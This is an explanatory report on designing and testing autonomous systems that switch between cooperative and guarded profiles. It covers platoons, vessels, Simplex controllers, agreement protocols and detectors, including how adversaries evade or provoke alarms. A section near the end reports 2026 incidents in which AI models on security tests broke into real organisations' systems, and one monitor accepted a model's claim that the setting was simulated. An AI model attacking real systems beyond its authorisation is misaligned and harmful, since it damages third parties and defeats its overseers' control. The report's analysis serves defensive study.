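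A team that could always pick the better plan in advance would succeed 99 per cent of the time with radio and 97 per cent without, at most two percentage points more than a team that always uses the second plan. If the radio failed halfway, choosing in advance might gain nothing, because both robots could already be in the lower valley. This is good evidence for a single robust profile, but only against lost communication, because Karabag and colleagues did not test an opponent that sends false positions or blocks a valley.

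Paine, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets*, did include protection against hostile movement. Their uncrewed vessels pass every steering and speed command through a filter, which assumes that each nearby vessel will make the worst move it is physically capable of. The filter then changes the command as little as possible to keep a safe distance. If two vessels are d metres apart and the safe distance is 15 metres, the margin is

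h = d² − 15²

The filter does not let h shrink faster than h per second, even if the other vessel heads straight at the autonomous one. If the other vessel can move at 2 metres per second and we ignore turning, the rule works out as follows.

| Distance | Margin h | What the filter requires |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 175 | Approach at no more than 2.4 m/s |
| 17 m | 64 | Move away at 0.1 m/s or more |
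| 16 m | 31 | Move away at 1.0 m/s or more |
| 15 m | 0 | Move away at 2.0 m/s or more |

The researchers simulated 100,000 encounters between vessels crossing a circle 64 metres wide. They counted an approach within 3 metres as a collision and one within 10 metres as a near miss.

| Method | Collisions | Near misses | Extra distance | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision regulations only | 34 | 929 | 3.6% | 22% |
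| Filter only | 0 | 174 | 25% | 24% |
| Both | 0 | 13 | 5.4% | 21% |

The filter alone caused long detours because it made vessels plan for the worst case. When the vessels also followed the regulations, they resolved most encounters early, and the filter added less than two percentage points of distance. No simulated vessel was hostile. In trials on the water, a human driver sometimes deliberately broke the regulations by heading as straight as possible for the other side, and the three uncrewed vessels avoided the driver's boat.

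That driver was stubborn but was not trying to exploit the filter. The distance table shows how someone could. A boat that comes within 17 metres makes the filtered vessel retreat, and if the boat keeps coming, it can control which way the vessel goes. The combined design therefore protects well against collisions, with little effort and without a second profile, but an adversary could still herd the vessel.

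Protection can even help when nobody attacks, as the filter of Anand and Pappas did for teams of language models. Protection therefore does not always have a downside, and engineers have to measure the downsides of each defence.

Such measurements don't show that using a defence lets an adversary study it. US forces therefore reserve some ways of operating their sensors, radios, navigation aids and weapons for war. These "wartime reserve modes" are valuable if opposing commanders don't know about them or misunderstand them, but an enemy who learns of them in advance could exploit or neutralise them. For example, a radar crew might never use a certain set of frequencies in exercises. If an enemy needs about two weeks to find a countermeasure, as Patt estimated for new weapons in Ukraine, a radar that uses its best mode every day in peacetime will have lost the advantage before a war begins.

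Reserve modes are a reason for a second profile even when running the guarded behaviour carries no penalty. But crews get less practice with a mode they have to hide, and testers cannot try it against the real enemy. Outsiders cannot check how well such modes work, so their existence is better evidence that militaries keep them than that they succeed.

### Comparing one profile with two

Whether adversaries are present "only some of the time" depends on the system. A public server may face hostile clients every day, so it has little use for a trusting profile. A robot in a locked warehouse may never meet an adversary. Small uncrewed boats fall between these extremes. Flanigan told TWZ that his company's vessels meet commercial shipping almost daily, but they also met Chinese warships in May and June.

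Suppose defending costs 2 units per mission, perhaps in fuel and delay, and an attack on an undefended system costs 500. Suppose also that the defence always works. If p is the share of missions that an adversary attacks, the average costs per mission are:

- always cooperating: 500p
- always defending: 2
- two profiles, with perfect recognition of attacks and no other costs: 2p

| Missions attacked | Always cooperate | Always defend | Two profiles | Most that a second profile can save |
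|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005 | 2 | 0.00002 | 0.005 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.498 |
| 1 in 250 | 2 | 2 | 0.008 | 1.992 |
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 2 | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| 1 in 2 | 250 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 500 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If one mission in 1,000 meets an attack, always cooperating is the better fixed profile. At one in 100, always defending is better. The two are equal when p is 2/500, or one in 250. The last column shows how much a system saves by having both profiles instead of the better fixed one, and the saving is largest near that break-even point. When attacks are extremely rare or constant, a second profile can save so little that even a small cost of building and testing it would outweigh the benefit.

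The same method gives break-even points for the experiments. The robots' plan designed for working radio has the higher average success rate if radio is missing on fewer than about 12 per cent of missions. Zyzzyva completes more requests than Aardvark on average unless the faulty client is active more than 41 per cent of the time. But a bank might accept a slower server all year and still find a full day without service intolerable.

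Because attackers respond to defences, p can also depend on the profile. If thieves learn that a platoon never defends itself, they may attack one mission in 100 instead of one in 1,000. The expected loss from always cooperating would then be 5 units instead of 0.5.

### Acting on a belief about teammates

A system can also adjust its behaviour gradually, according to how likely it thinks it is that a particular teammate is hostile. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, trained teams of simulated agents in this way. At the start of each game, an adversary may take over one agent, and the others do not know which. Each honest agent works as follows:

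1. It keeps a record of what it has seen and done.
2. From this record, a neural network estimates the probability that each agent is hostile.
3. The agent chooses an action that should work well given these probabilities, assuming that a hostile agent will do the worst it can.

Under Bayes' rule, such a belief can change quickly. Suppose one teammate in 1,000 is hostile, and a hostile teammate is ten times as likely as an honest one to make a certain odd move. After one odd move, the probability that the teammate is hostile is about 1 in 100. After two independent odd moves it is 1 in 11, and after three it is 1 in 2. The break-even point in the previous example was 1 in 250, so an agent in that situation should start to defend itself after the first odd move. The teammate would be honest about 99 times in 100, but defending needlessly does much less harm than an attack.

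The researchers compared their method with a version that lacked the belief and treated every teammate as a possible enemy throughout. They proved that, given enough time, a policy based on correctly updated beliefs does at least as well as that version against the worst adversary, because the beliefs converge on the truth. In three test games, the trained agents came close to the best possible score under attack and cooperated about as well as ordinary agents when there was no adversary. Across a wider range of attacks and faults, their average score was about 6 per cent higher than the other methods' in two of the games and 25 per cent higher in the third, a StarCraft battle.

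The battle shows how a fixed suspicion of everyone can fail. In one run without beliefs, the hostile agent moved forward as if to help. Two damaged teammates retreated, expecting it to cover them, which exposed a third to enemy fire. Agents with beliefs resisted the hostile agent, protected their damaged members and concentrated their fire.

The proof gives little assurance about short games, because the beliefs may not have time to converge. Li, Guo and colleagues also assume a single adversary that controls the same agent throughout a game. A real attacker could take over a truck halfway through a journey, after the others have learned to trust it, or control two trucks that each report the other as trustworthy. The researchers regard several adversaries and intermittent attacks as straightforward extensions, but did not test either in these experiments.

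### The cost of a second profile

A second profile gives engineers more to verify. If each of six trucks can be in a cooperative or a guarded profile, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and 62 of them mix the two profiles. Some of these mixtures are dangerous even though each profile is safe when all the trucks use it. For example, the lead truck might become guarded and stop transmitting while the follower stays cooperative and keeps a gap of 2.5 metres, which is safe only with a radio warning.

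Code that runs only in emergencies also tends to be poor. For Byzantine protocols, Clement and colleagues reject the computer scientist Butler Lampson's advice to handle the normal case and the worst case separately. Lampson's reason was that the normal case must be fast, while the worst case need only make some progress. They argue that an attacker can push a system off its fast path and that programmers make mistakes or leave work unfinished on the rarely used path. The recovery procedures of PBFT and Zyzzyva support this argument. Aardvark has a single robust way of handling requests, and its designers accepted no shortcut that would make it slower under attack.

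The argument for always using the robust path is strongest for systems where attacks may come at any time and that path is fast enough for most users. It is weaker for a truck platoon, which would save little fuel if its trucks always kept the gap needed to guard against a hostile leader.

Engineers can avoid some of the extra verification by using the same safety filter under every profile. The filter that Paine and colleagues used takes whatever command the rest of the software proposes, so the proof that it prevents collisions doesn't depend on which rules produced the command. One proof covers both profiles and any mixture of them, as long as its assumptions hold. It assumes that the vessel has the other vessels' correct positions, has correct limits on how fast they can move and turn, and can move as fast as they can. Fictitious vessels would violate the first assumption. Wind, currents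 or crowding can also leave no safe command. The filter then relaxes its limit as little as possible and steers hard towards safety.

If a hostile boat were pushing the vessel off course, the filter would guard against a collision under either profile. The profile would determine whether the vessel keeps giving way, turns for home or calls a crewed ship for help.

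## How a system changes profile, and how the change is tested

A system with a cooperative profile for ordinary conditions and a guarded one for adversaries also needs a way to get from one to the other. The change has four parts:

- A detector estimates from sensor readings and messages whether an adversary is present.
- A switching rule sets the profile for each output of the detector.
- The transition is the time the system spends between profiles, for instance while a truck drops back from a gap of 2.5 metres to one of 12.5.
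- The way back is the rule for returning to the cooperative profile.

Changing profile can itself cause a crash if the lead truck stops broadcasting while the follower is still 2.5 metres behind, as in the earlier example of mixed profiles. It is safer for the lead truck to announce the change, keep broadcasting until the follower confirms that it has lengthened the gap, and only then go silent. If someone jams the confirmation, the lead truck keeps broadcasting, which gives away its position but avoids a collision.

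### A simple controller that takes over

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which pairs two controllers. The complex controller normally runs the system and may be a neural network that nobody can prove safe. The safety controller does less but is simple enough to verify. In Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, the safety controller performs a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

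A decision module chooses between the two. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines its rule with two sets of states. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit. It is recoverable if the safety controller, starting from there, can keep the system safe from then on. A truck travelling at 25 metres per second, 20 metres from a wall, is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything. The state is not recoverable, because a truck that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 52.1 metres to stop. In each control period, the design works as follows:

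1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. If that state is recoverable, the system carries out the command.
4. If not, the safety controller takes over while the present state is still recoverable.

With a control period of a tenth of a second, the truck covers 2.5 metres before the next decision. The module therefore has to switch about 54.6 metres from the wall.

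This rule applies whatever the cause of the trouble, so engineers don't have to solve the hard problem of telling a jammer from a broken radio. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) uses it on a drone, where the safety controller takes over as soon as a fault or an attack makes the drone violate its safe limits.

Like the vessels' safety filter, the rule protects only the properties that define the safe states, so a hostile boat could still herd a vessel off its route. The module also needs accurate information about the surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that it is often difficult to build a guard that perceives other vehicles without using AI. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that safety is lost if a fault in the operating system crashes the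 decision module or the safety controller. An attacker who can crash either one can cause the same loss.

Another difficulty is that a cautious module switches too early and wastes the complex controller's abilities. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) worked on this in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, using a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path along a pavement. How large an error the robot can recover from depends on how sharply the path bends. A single region of recoverable errors that holds for every bend is small, so they computed a separate region for each narrow range of bends before the robot set out. On the way, the module uses only the regions for the bends just ahead. It also has several safety controllers to choose from, and it allows a command if any of them could bring the robot back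 afterwards.

The module's calculation took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, under a tenth of the control period. The robot stayed within its limit both when the researchers injected faults and when the complex controller was a neural network trained by imitation.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, dropped the requirement to prove the safety controller correct in advance. Their module checks commands while the system runs, and they proved that this design is safe. The module prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks that occasionally gave unsafe commands. However, the design needs more computation during operation, when time is short.

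### Levels of service and conditional certificates

Simplex has one fallback for one machine, but cooperating vehicles can lose their conditions one at a time. KARYON, a European research project that ran from 2011 to 2014, gave each vehicle function several levels of service. For a truck that follows another, the levels could be the gaps of 2.5, 12.5 and 25.5 metres calculated earlier. The design works in this order:

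1. Before the vehicle enters service, engineers write safety rules for each level, such as how recent the radio data must be.
2. While the vehicle drives, a small trusted program called the safety kernel checks those rules.
3. The kernel selects the highest level whose rules hold, and the vehicle adjusts its behaviour.
4. The lowest level relies only on parts whose behaviour the engineers have established in advance, so it is always available.

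*Conditional Safety Certification of Open Adaptive Systems* (Schneider and Trapp, 2013) addresses the related problem of machines from different makers meeting for the first time in the field, with no engineer there to analyse the combination. Each machine carries a conditional safety certificate, which lists the guarantees it can give and what it demands from its partners in return. A following truck's certificate might offer a safe gap of 2.5 metres if the lead truck guarantees warnings within a tenth of a second, and 12.5 metres if it does not. When two trucks meet, their software matches demands with guarantees and picks the best compatible combination. If the leader later withdraws its guarantee, the follower switches to the 12.5-metre gap.

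Both designs check an environment assumption automatically during operation. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) does the same inside a single system. It derives each component's switching rule from that component's own assumptions and guarantees, so engineers do not have to search the joint states of the whole system.

These checks are better at detecting faults than deliberate deception. A false speed report that arrives on time satisfies any rule about how recent the data must be, and a hostile leader can offer a false guarantee. At least one rule must therefore compare the leader's reports with the follower's own radar data.

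### Agreement protocols with a fallback

Members that vote on a shared decision face a dilemma. A protocol that relies on timely messages can bear more liars, but it is generally insecure if messages come late. Blum, Katz and Loss (2019), in *Synchronous Consensus with Optimal Asynchronous Fallback Guarantees*, asked how much of both advantages one protocol can have. Let s be the number of liars it bears when messages are timely, and a the smaller number it bears when they may take any length of time. They proved that, with signatures, such a protocol exists if and only if

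a + 2s < n

For 13 trucks, this allows the following choices.

| Protocol | Liars tolerated if messages are timely | Liars tolerated if delays have no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on timely messages | 6 | No guarantee |
| Allows for any delay | 4 | 4 |
| Combined | 5 | 2 |

The combined protocol runs two stages one after the other:

1. Every member broadcasts its signed vote for a fixed number of rounds. A member that ends up with at least 2a + 1 valid votes adopts the majority. Otherwise it keeps its own vote.
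2. The members put the results into a second protocol that works however long messages take. It uses random coin flips, which avoid the rule that no fixed method can guarantee a decision under unlimited delays.

If messages are timely, all honest members leave the first stage with the same vote, and the second stage preserves a unanimous vote even with s liars. If messages are late, the first stage may not bring honest members to the same vote. But it cannot overturn a view they all share, because at most a of the 2a + 1 votes come from liars. The second stage then brings the honest members to agreement.

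Blum and colleagues assume that honest members do not know whether the network is slow. Members never have to work this out, because the protocol runs both stages either way. The protocol therefore has no detector for an adversary to deceive, but it always uses the time and messages that the second stage needs.

By contrast, the protocol in Spiegelman's *In Search for an Optimal Authenticated Byzantine Agreement* (2020) tries a fast method first and starts a slower, randomised one only if late messages have prevented a decision. The number of messages in the fast method grows with the number of members that actually fail, so a healthy team sends few. Late messages never make the fast method produce conflicting decisions, so the members can safely wait to see whether they need the slower one.

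### Switching among models of the world

A system can also change its model of the other party without changing its own rules. A car following another driver cannot know whether the driver is looking for a parking space, hurrying somewhere or about to change lanes. In *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World*, Creighton (2018) describes Platzer's proposal that the car carry a model of each possibility and switch between them as events make each one more or less likely.

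The car's following distance depends on how it uses the probabilities. Suppose it gives 90 per cent to "hurrying" and 10 per cent to "looking for a parking space", which could mean sudden braking. It will follow too closely one time in ten if it plans for only the most likely model, but will keep the longer gap if it plans for every model with a probability above 1 per cent.

An adversary can earn such a system's trust by behaving normally at first. In the earlier example, where one teammate in 1,000 is hostile, suppose hostile teammates make the odd move 10 per cent of the time and honest ones 1 per cent. Each ordinary move then makes hostility slightly less likely, and after 50 of them the estimate has fallen from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 117,000. It then takes two odd moves to bring the estimate back to nearly 1 in 1,000. Designers can prevent this by never letting the estimate fall below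 its starting value, but the system then stays somewhat suspicious of honest teammates.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose an adversary attacks one mission in 1,000, and a detector catches 95 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary missions. In 100,000 missions there are 100 attacks, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms on the other 99,900 missions. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, about 9 per cent, are for real attacks.

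Whether that is good enough depends on what the system does after an alarm. In the earlier invented figures, guarding a mission costs 2 units and a successful attack costs 500. Suppose instead that the guarded response is an emergency stop on a motorway, which costs 100 units on average because it risks a rear-end crash. The totals for 100,000 missions are as follows.

| Rule | Alarms acted on | Attacks that succeed | Total cost at 2 per switch | Total cost at 100 per switch |
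|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switch | 0 | 100 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Switch at every alarm | 1,094 | 5 | 4,700 | 111,900 |
| Switch when two independent detectors agree | 100 | 10 | 5,100 | 14,900 |

The system should act on every alarm if the expected loss from a switch is below about 43 units, even though more than nine in ten alarms are false. If switching is dangerous enough to exceed that loss, acting on every alarm is worse than having no detector. Adding a second detector with the same error rates makes about 90 per cent of the joint alarms correct, provided the two detectors make their mistakes independently. Mistakes would not be independent if both detectors read the same camera.

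A system can also respond in stages. A truck might increase its distance from the vehicle ahead at the first alarm, since a longer gap does little harm, and leave the motorway only when a second source confirms the threat.

In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million records in two stages to find out whether its AI models had reached the internet during tests that should have been offline. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million records, which an AI model then reviewed. The search found the four serious incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. Anthropic had time to review these records because the events were in the past, whereas a truck may have to respond within a second.

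The false-alarm rate also has to be set for the right unit, whether that is a single check or a whole trip. If a detector checks for attacks once a minute on an eight-hour trip and has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm at each check, it will raise at least one false alarm on more than 99 per cent of trips. To keep false alarms to 1 per cent of trips, the detector can raise one at only about 1 in 48,000 checks.

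All these figures are for an adversary that ignores the detector. Suppose testers tried 20 kinds of attack equally often, and the detector caught every attack except those of one kind. Its measured detection rate would be 95 per cent. An adversary who learns which kind it misses will use only that kind, and the rate will fall to zero. The system then misses all 100 attacks and still switches profile for 999 false alarms, so at 2 units per switch it does slightly worse than a system that never switches.

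### Staying below the alarm

An adversary that knows the alarm's threshold can do as much harm as possible without reaching it. In Clement and colleagues' server tests, the hostile leader did this by delaying its messages 10 milliseconds, too short a delay to make the other servers replace it.

Suppose a drone compares its GPS position with its own estimate of its movements and raises an alarm if the gap between them grows by more than 5 metres in a second. An attacker who shifts the GPS signal by 1 metre per second never triggers the alarm, but after ten minutes the drone is 600 metres off course. A better detector adds up the changes in the gap over the whole flight. But the drone's own estimate also drifts, and if that drift can reach 0.1 metres per second, an attacker can hide a shift of the same size, or 60 metres in ten minutes.

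The improvement is useful because engineers can plan for a limit of 60 metres. If the drone stays an extra 60 metres from anything it must not hit, an attack too small to detect is also too small to cause a collision. Engineers can then treat the undetected attack as a disturbance within a known limit, which an ordinary proof can cover.

FORESEEN's *Report on the use case and requirement definitions* (2026), from an Italian research project, describes a way to detect attacks on vehicle platoons with model checking:

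1. A simulator records the speed and acceleration of each vehicle and the distances between vehicles, typically every tenth of a second.
2. A program compares the record with reference records to infer the platoon's operating mode, such as which control strategy the vehicles are using.
3. It replaces the numbers with labels, including eight for acceleration. The boundaries between labels depend on what is usual in that mode.
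4. A second program turns the labelled record into a formal model, and a model checker tests it against properties such as how vehicles accelerate when they are close together.

The researchers choose the properties by comparing normal records with records of attacks. The method includes distances from both radar and GPS, so an attacker who falsifies only one of them may leave a contradiction. Engineers can also learn what was wrong from the violated property, which they couldn't do from an alarm alone.

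An attacker who knows the method could evade it in at least two ways. The first is to make changes too small to move any reading across a label boundary, which the model checker can't detect. The second is to make the traffic resemble another mode, which might move the boundaries, since they depend on the inferred mode. The program can also skip time steps to save computation. If it keeps one reading per second, it may miss half a second of hard braking. FORESEEN describes its tests of the tools as an initial validation on simulated platoons, so the tools need more work before they could serve as a detector inside a moving truck.

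### Provoking the alarm

An adversary may also want the system to switch profiles. In July 2023, protesters in San Francisco put traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis. Each car stopped and didn't move until someone removed the cone. Stopping is a reasonable rule for a car with an unexplained object on its bonnet, and nobody was hurt. But a cone costs a few dollars and takes no technical skill to use, and it kept the cars from driving at all.

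Returning a stopped car to normal driving was the weak point, because it needed a person at the car. If a technician takes 20 minutes to reach and release each car, a single protester who places one cone a minute can keep 20 technicians busy.

An attacker can also exploit rules that return a truck to its normal profile automatically. If the truck stays in its guarded profile for ten minutes after each alarm, and one second of jamming is enough to raise an alarm, an attacker can keep it there all day with six seconds of jamming an hour. If the truck returns sooner, an attacker can wait briefly until it leaves the guarded profile and then attack. Lengthening the stay after each repeated alarm helps against the attacker who waits, but it means even less jamming is needed to keep the truck in its guarded profile.

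Some protocols make provocation harder by requiring evidence that a few liars cannot produce. *From Few to Many Faults* (2025) presents an agreement protocol for timely networks that tolerates up to t liars, where t is less than half of the members. A member starts the fallback only once it has a certificate made of t + 1 signatures. With seven trucks and t = 3, the certificate needs four signatures, so three liars cannot produce it alone. They cannot block it either, because the four honest trucks can supply all the signatures. The proof of agreement also covers the case where a liar obtains a certificate and shows it to only some of the others.

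The certificate shows that at least one honest member requested the fallback, but that request may have been mistaken. A roadside jammer could make every honest truck request it at once. The more general protection is a guarded profile in which the system still does its job. If trucks responded to an alarm by stopping, thieves could trigger one to stop a truck. Responding with a 25.5-metre gap uses some extra fuel, but thieves gain nothing by triggering the alarm.

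### Why two safe profiles can be unsafe when alternated

Each switch starts a profile in whatever state the other one left behind, and repeated switching can build up errors that neither profile would cause alone. Consider a truck with two numbers to keep at zero, its position error in metres and its speed error in metres per second. In each step, the two invented profiles act as follows:

- Profile A removes any speed error, but leaves a position error of twice that number. It also removes any position error that was there before.
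- Profile B removes any position error, but leaves a speed error of twice that number. It also removes any speed error that was there before.

Under either profile alone, every error disappears within two steps. The table starts with the truck 1 metre out of position.

| Step | Profile A only | Profile B only | B and A in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 m | 1 m | 1 m |
| 1 | No error | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
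| 2 | No error | No error | 4 m |
| 3 | No error | No error | 8 m/s |
| 4 | No error | No error | 16 m |

The proofs that each profile is stable can both be correct without covering the adversarial case in the last column. An adversary who can set off the alarm and then let it lapse can choose when the system switches between profiles.

One of the two standard remedies is a dwell time, a minimum stay in each profile. In the example, a stay of two steps is enough, because each profile then clears the error before the other takes over. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a version of this to determine when the complex controller may take back control. However, the system cannot respond to anything new during the stay, and an attacker may know how long it lasts.

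The other remedy is to find a single measure of error that shrinks under every profile. If such a measure exists, switching in any order is harmless. The truck example has no such measure, since the error grows. Jäger and colleagues rely on such a measure near the centre of the path, so their robot hands control back when its error is small enough rather than after a fixed time. They set the threshold for handing back inside the boundary of that central region, so that a robot near the edge does not keep switching back and forth. The module may switch from one safety controller to another only if the new one recovers faster. Since the number of controllers is finite, these switches must eventually end.

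A sudden change can also be a problem in itself, for example if the two controllers steer in different directions. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) therefore replaces the switch with a weighted mixture:

command = w₁ × (complex controller) + w₂ × (safety controller)

Shifting the weights gradually gives a smoother ride, but a mixture of two safe commands may be unsafe. If one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the average of their commands leads straight into it. Jäger and colleagues mention this kind of cancellation as a reason such mixtures are hard to prove safe.

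### Testing the change

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets separate testing rules for an autonomous weapon's operating states and for the transitions between them. After the weapon's initial operational tests, testers must check software changes and identify any new operating states. "Each new or revised operating state will undergo appropriate and tailored additional T&E" (test and evaluation). Changes to the table of transitions between states "may require whole system follow-on operational T&E". The department's testing office decides when these two rules apply.

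A small change can justify a complete retest because it can add many possible moves between operating states. A system with six states has up to 30 moves from one state to another. A seventh state adds up to 12 more, and some of them may create new loops like the one between profiles A and B. The directive covers only weapons, but the Department of Defense recommends its principles for all autonomous systems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that.

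Each of the four parts needs its own tests. To measure the detector's false alarms, testers need long records of ordinary operation. About 3,000 missions without a false alarm are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 missions. When testing for missed attacks, the number of trials matters less than whether the attackers know how the detector works and can try again after a failure.

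The switching rule is usually small enough for model checking, which can show, for instance, that no sequence of alarms leaves two trucks waiting for each other forever. To test the switch itself, testers should raise the alarm at the worst moments, such as when the gap between trucks is shortest, on a bend, or while another truck is joining. To test the return, they can have the attacker stop until the system switches back, and then attack again.

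Changes that involve people need testing too. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a ground vehicle that pulls over when it sees a construction crew and calls a remote operator, who steers it past the crew. The vehicle then resumes driving itself. The guidebook recommends testing these transitions as well as the autonomous driving. A sensible test would include an operator who is busy with another vehicle when the call comes.

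Testers should also try the defence when nobody attacks. Gross, Schmidl and colleagues (2023), in *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods*, studied teams of learned agents whose observations an attacker alters slightly. A filter tries to restore the true observation but sometimes makes mistakes, even on clean data, so they set out four combinations for model checking: with and without the attack, each with and without the filter. The same grid works for a guarded profile, and running that profile without an attack shows how much false alarms reduce performance.

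A switching rule that works in a simple model may act too late on a real machine. When Jäger and colleagues simulated their robot with the same equations they had used in the proof, predicting one step ahead was enough. They then used a more realistic simulator to find how far ahead the module had to predict, and trials on the physical robot confirmed that the result was close to reality.

### Acting by the rules of the wrong scenario

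In 2026, AI models from Anthropic followed the rules of an exercise while connected to the real world. They were taking security tests that required them to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and in four incidents they broke into real organisations' systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, treated the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated in their written reasoning. The company's harsher assessment in September found that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. The three incidents it studied in depth went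 wrong in different parts of the change from one set of rules to another.

- **Claude Mythos 5** had strong evidence that its surroundings were real, but its reasoning repeatedly called them a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer evidence, its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** correctly identified its target as a real company, but assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Here the detector worked and the switching rule was wrong.
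- **An internal research model** spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. Later it recognised the mistake and stopped at once. In most reruns, however, it continued the attack.

The evidence in the first case was detectable. Separate copies of Mythos 5, which saw each output without the history of the task, were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system. This suggests that a separate program with no task to finish should decide which scenario applies. That program should not rely on the model's own account. One of Anthropic's monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the setting was simulated. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour when Anthropic tested them on it.

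Anthropic has built its first security exercise that mixes signs of simulation with signs of reality and has no solution within the permitted scope. In that test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. But the newer models did so only after stating that the setting was simulated, which was true. A model that can tell simulated systems from real ones would give the same result here as a model that calls everything a simulation. To distinguish the two, testers also need cases with real systems, such as machines that they own and can do without.

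## What separate scenario results show when put together

Suppose engineers have checked a platoon in heavy rain, with a worn brake and with a silent radio, and the trucks stayed apart each time. To conclude that the trucks will stay apart in use, the engineers need four premises:

1. The scenarios cover everything that can happen.
2. The conditions do not interact, so problems that are harmless one at a time are also harmless together.
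3. Each result is correct for its own scenario.
4. The system has not changed since the checks.

Proofs can sometimes satisfy the first two premises by logic alone. If one proof covers every warning that arrives within a tenth of a second, and another covers every warning that arrives later or not at all, no other possibility remains. Both proofs must allow for the same roads and brakes, and they must also cover changes during a journey. If one proof covers journeys on which the radio always works, and another covers journeys on which it never works, neither covers a journey on which the radio fails halfway.

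### Coverage

Each test covers only one case, so testers have to choose which cases to run. The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know of them and whether they are safe. Unsafe scenarios that nobody has thought of are the hardest to deal with. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) point out in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* that an obstacle may be dangerous only when other obstacles stand in particular places. A tester who moves one obstacle at a time could miss the danger.

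Hodge and colleagues' own method uses two language models on a laptop. One writes scenarios from descriptions of the system, its requirements and its surroundings, and the other criticises them. The scenarios then run in a simulator, and the program produces variations on the unusual ones or tries something new. In simulation, the method found hazards at a higher rate than the baseline methods. But it may miss whatever the descriptions leave out, and Hodge and colleagues accept that they may be incomplete.

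Tests can also cover the right condition but miss the value that causes a failure. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, lost in 1996. A number conversion in its software failed because the rocket's horizontal velocity was higher than that of its predecessor, Ariane 4. A tester could have tested horizontal velocity and still missed the failure by trying only Ariane 4's speeds.

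### Combinations

The two-truck calculation shows how conditions can interact. A 16-metre gap is enough if the following truck either has no radio warnings or has weaker brakes than the lead truck, but a truck with both problems needs 25.5 metres.

If ten problems can each be present or absent, ten tests are enough to try each one alone, but there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Those ten tests and one under perfect conditions cover 11 of them. The other 1,013 all have two or more problems at once.

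Real software failures, however, seem to take only a few conditions to trigger. Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies.

| Software | Finding |
|---|---|
| Medical devices recalled in the United States | Of 109 recalls with enough detail, tests of every pair of settings could have found 97 per cent; the most complex failure needed four conditions |
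| Early versions of the Mozilla browser and Apache server | Over 70 per cent of failures needed one or two conditions, and none needed more than six |
| Planning software for a NASA spacecraft | Tests of every pair found over 80 per cent of two kinds of planning bug, but only about half of the engine and interface bugs |

In all the software for which Kuhn and colleagues had counts of the conditions involved in each failure, the most complex failures involved four to six. Kuhn works at NIST, the US standards institute, and NIST's *Our Research Program* now states that all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports involved at most six conditions.

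One test can cover many small combinations of conditions at once, which makes testing much more practical. For ten yes-or-no conditions, six tests are enough to try every pair in all four ways: both present, both absent, and each without the other.

| Test | Conditions present |
|---|---|
| 1 | All ten |
| 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | A, E, F, G |
| 4 | B, E, H, I |
| 5 | C, F, H, J |
| 6 | D, G, I, J |

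Every condition is present in test 1, so any two occur together there. Each condition also occurs in two of the other five tests, and no two conditions occur in the same two, so each occurs at least once without the other. Any two conditions appear in at most four of those five tests, so at least one test has neither. Covering larger combinations takes more tests. For 20 inputs with ten possible values each, Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests could cover every combination of four values, compared with 10²⁰ for every combination of all 20.

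NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* says that in several studies, tests covering combinations of four to six factors found all the faults that exhaustive testing had found, though this does not guarantee the same result for other software. There are also reasons to trust the method less when an adversary is present.

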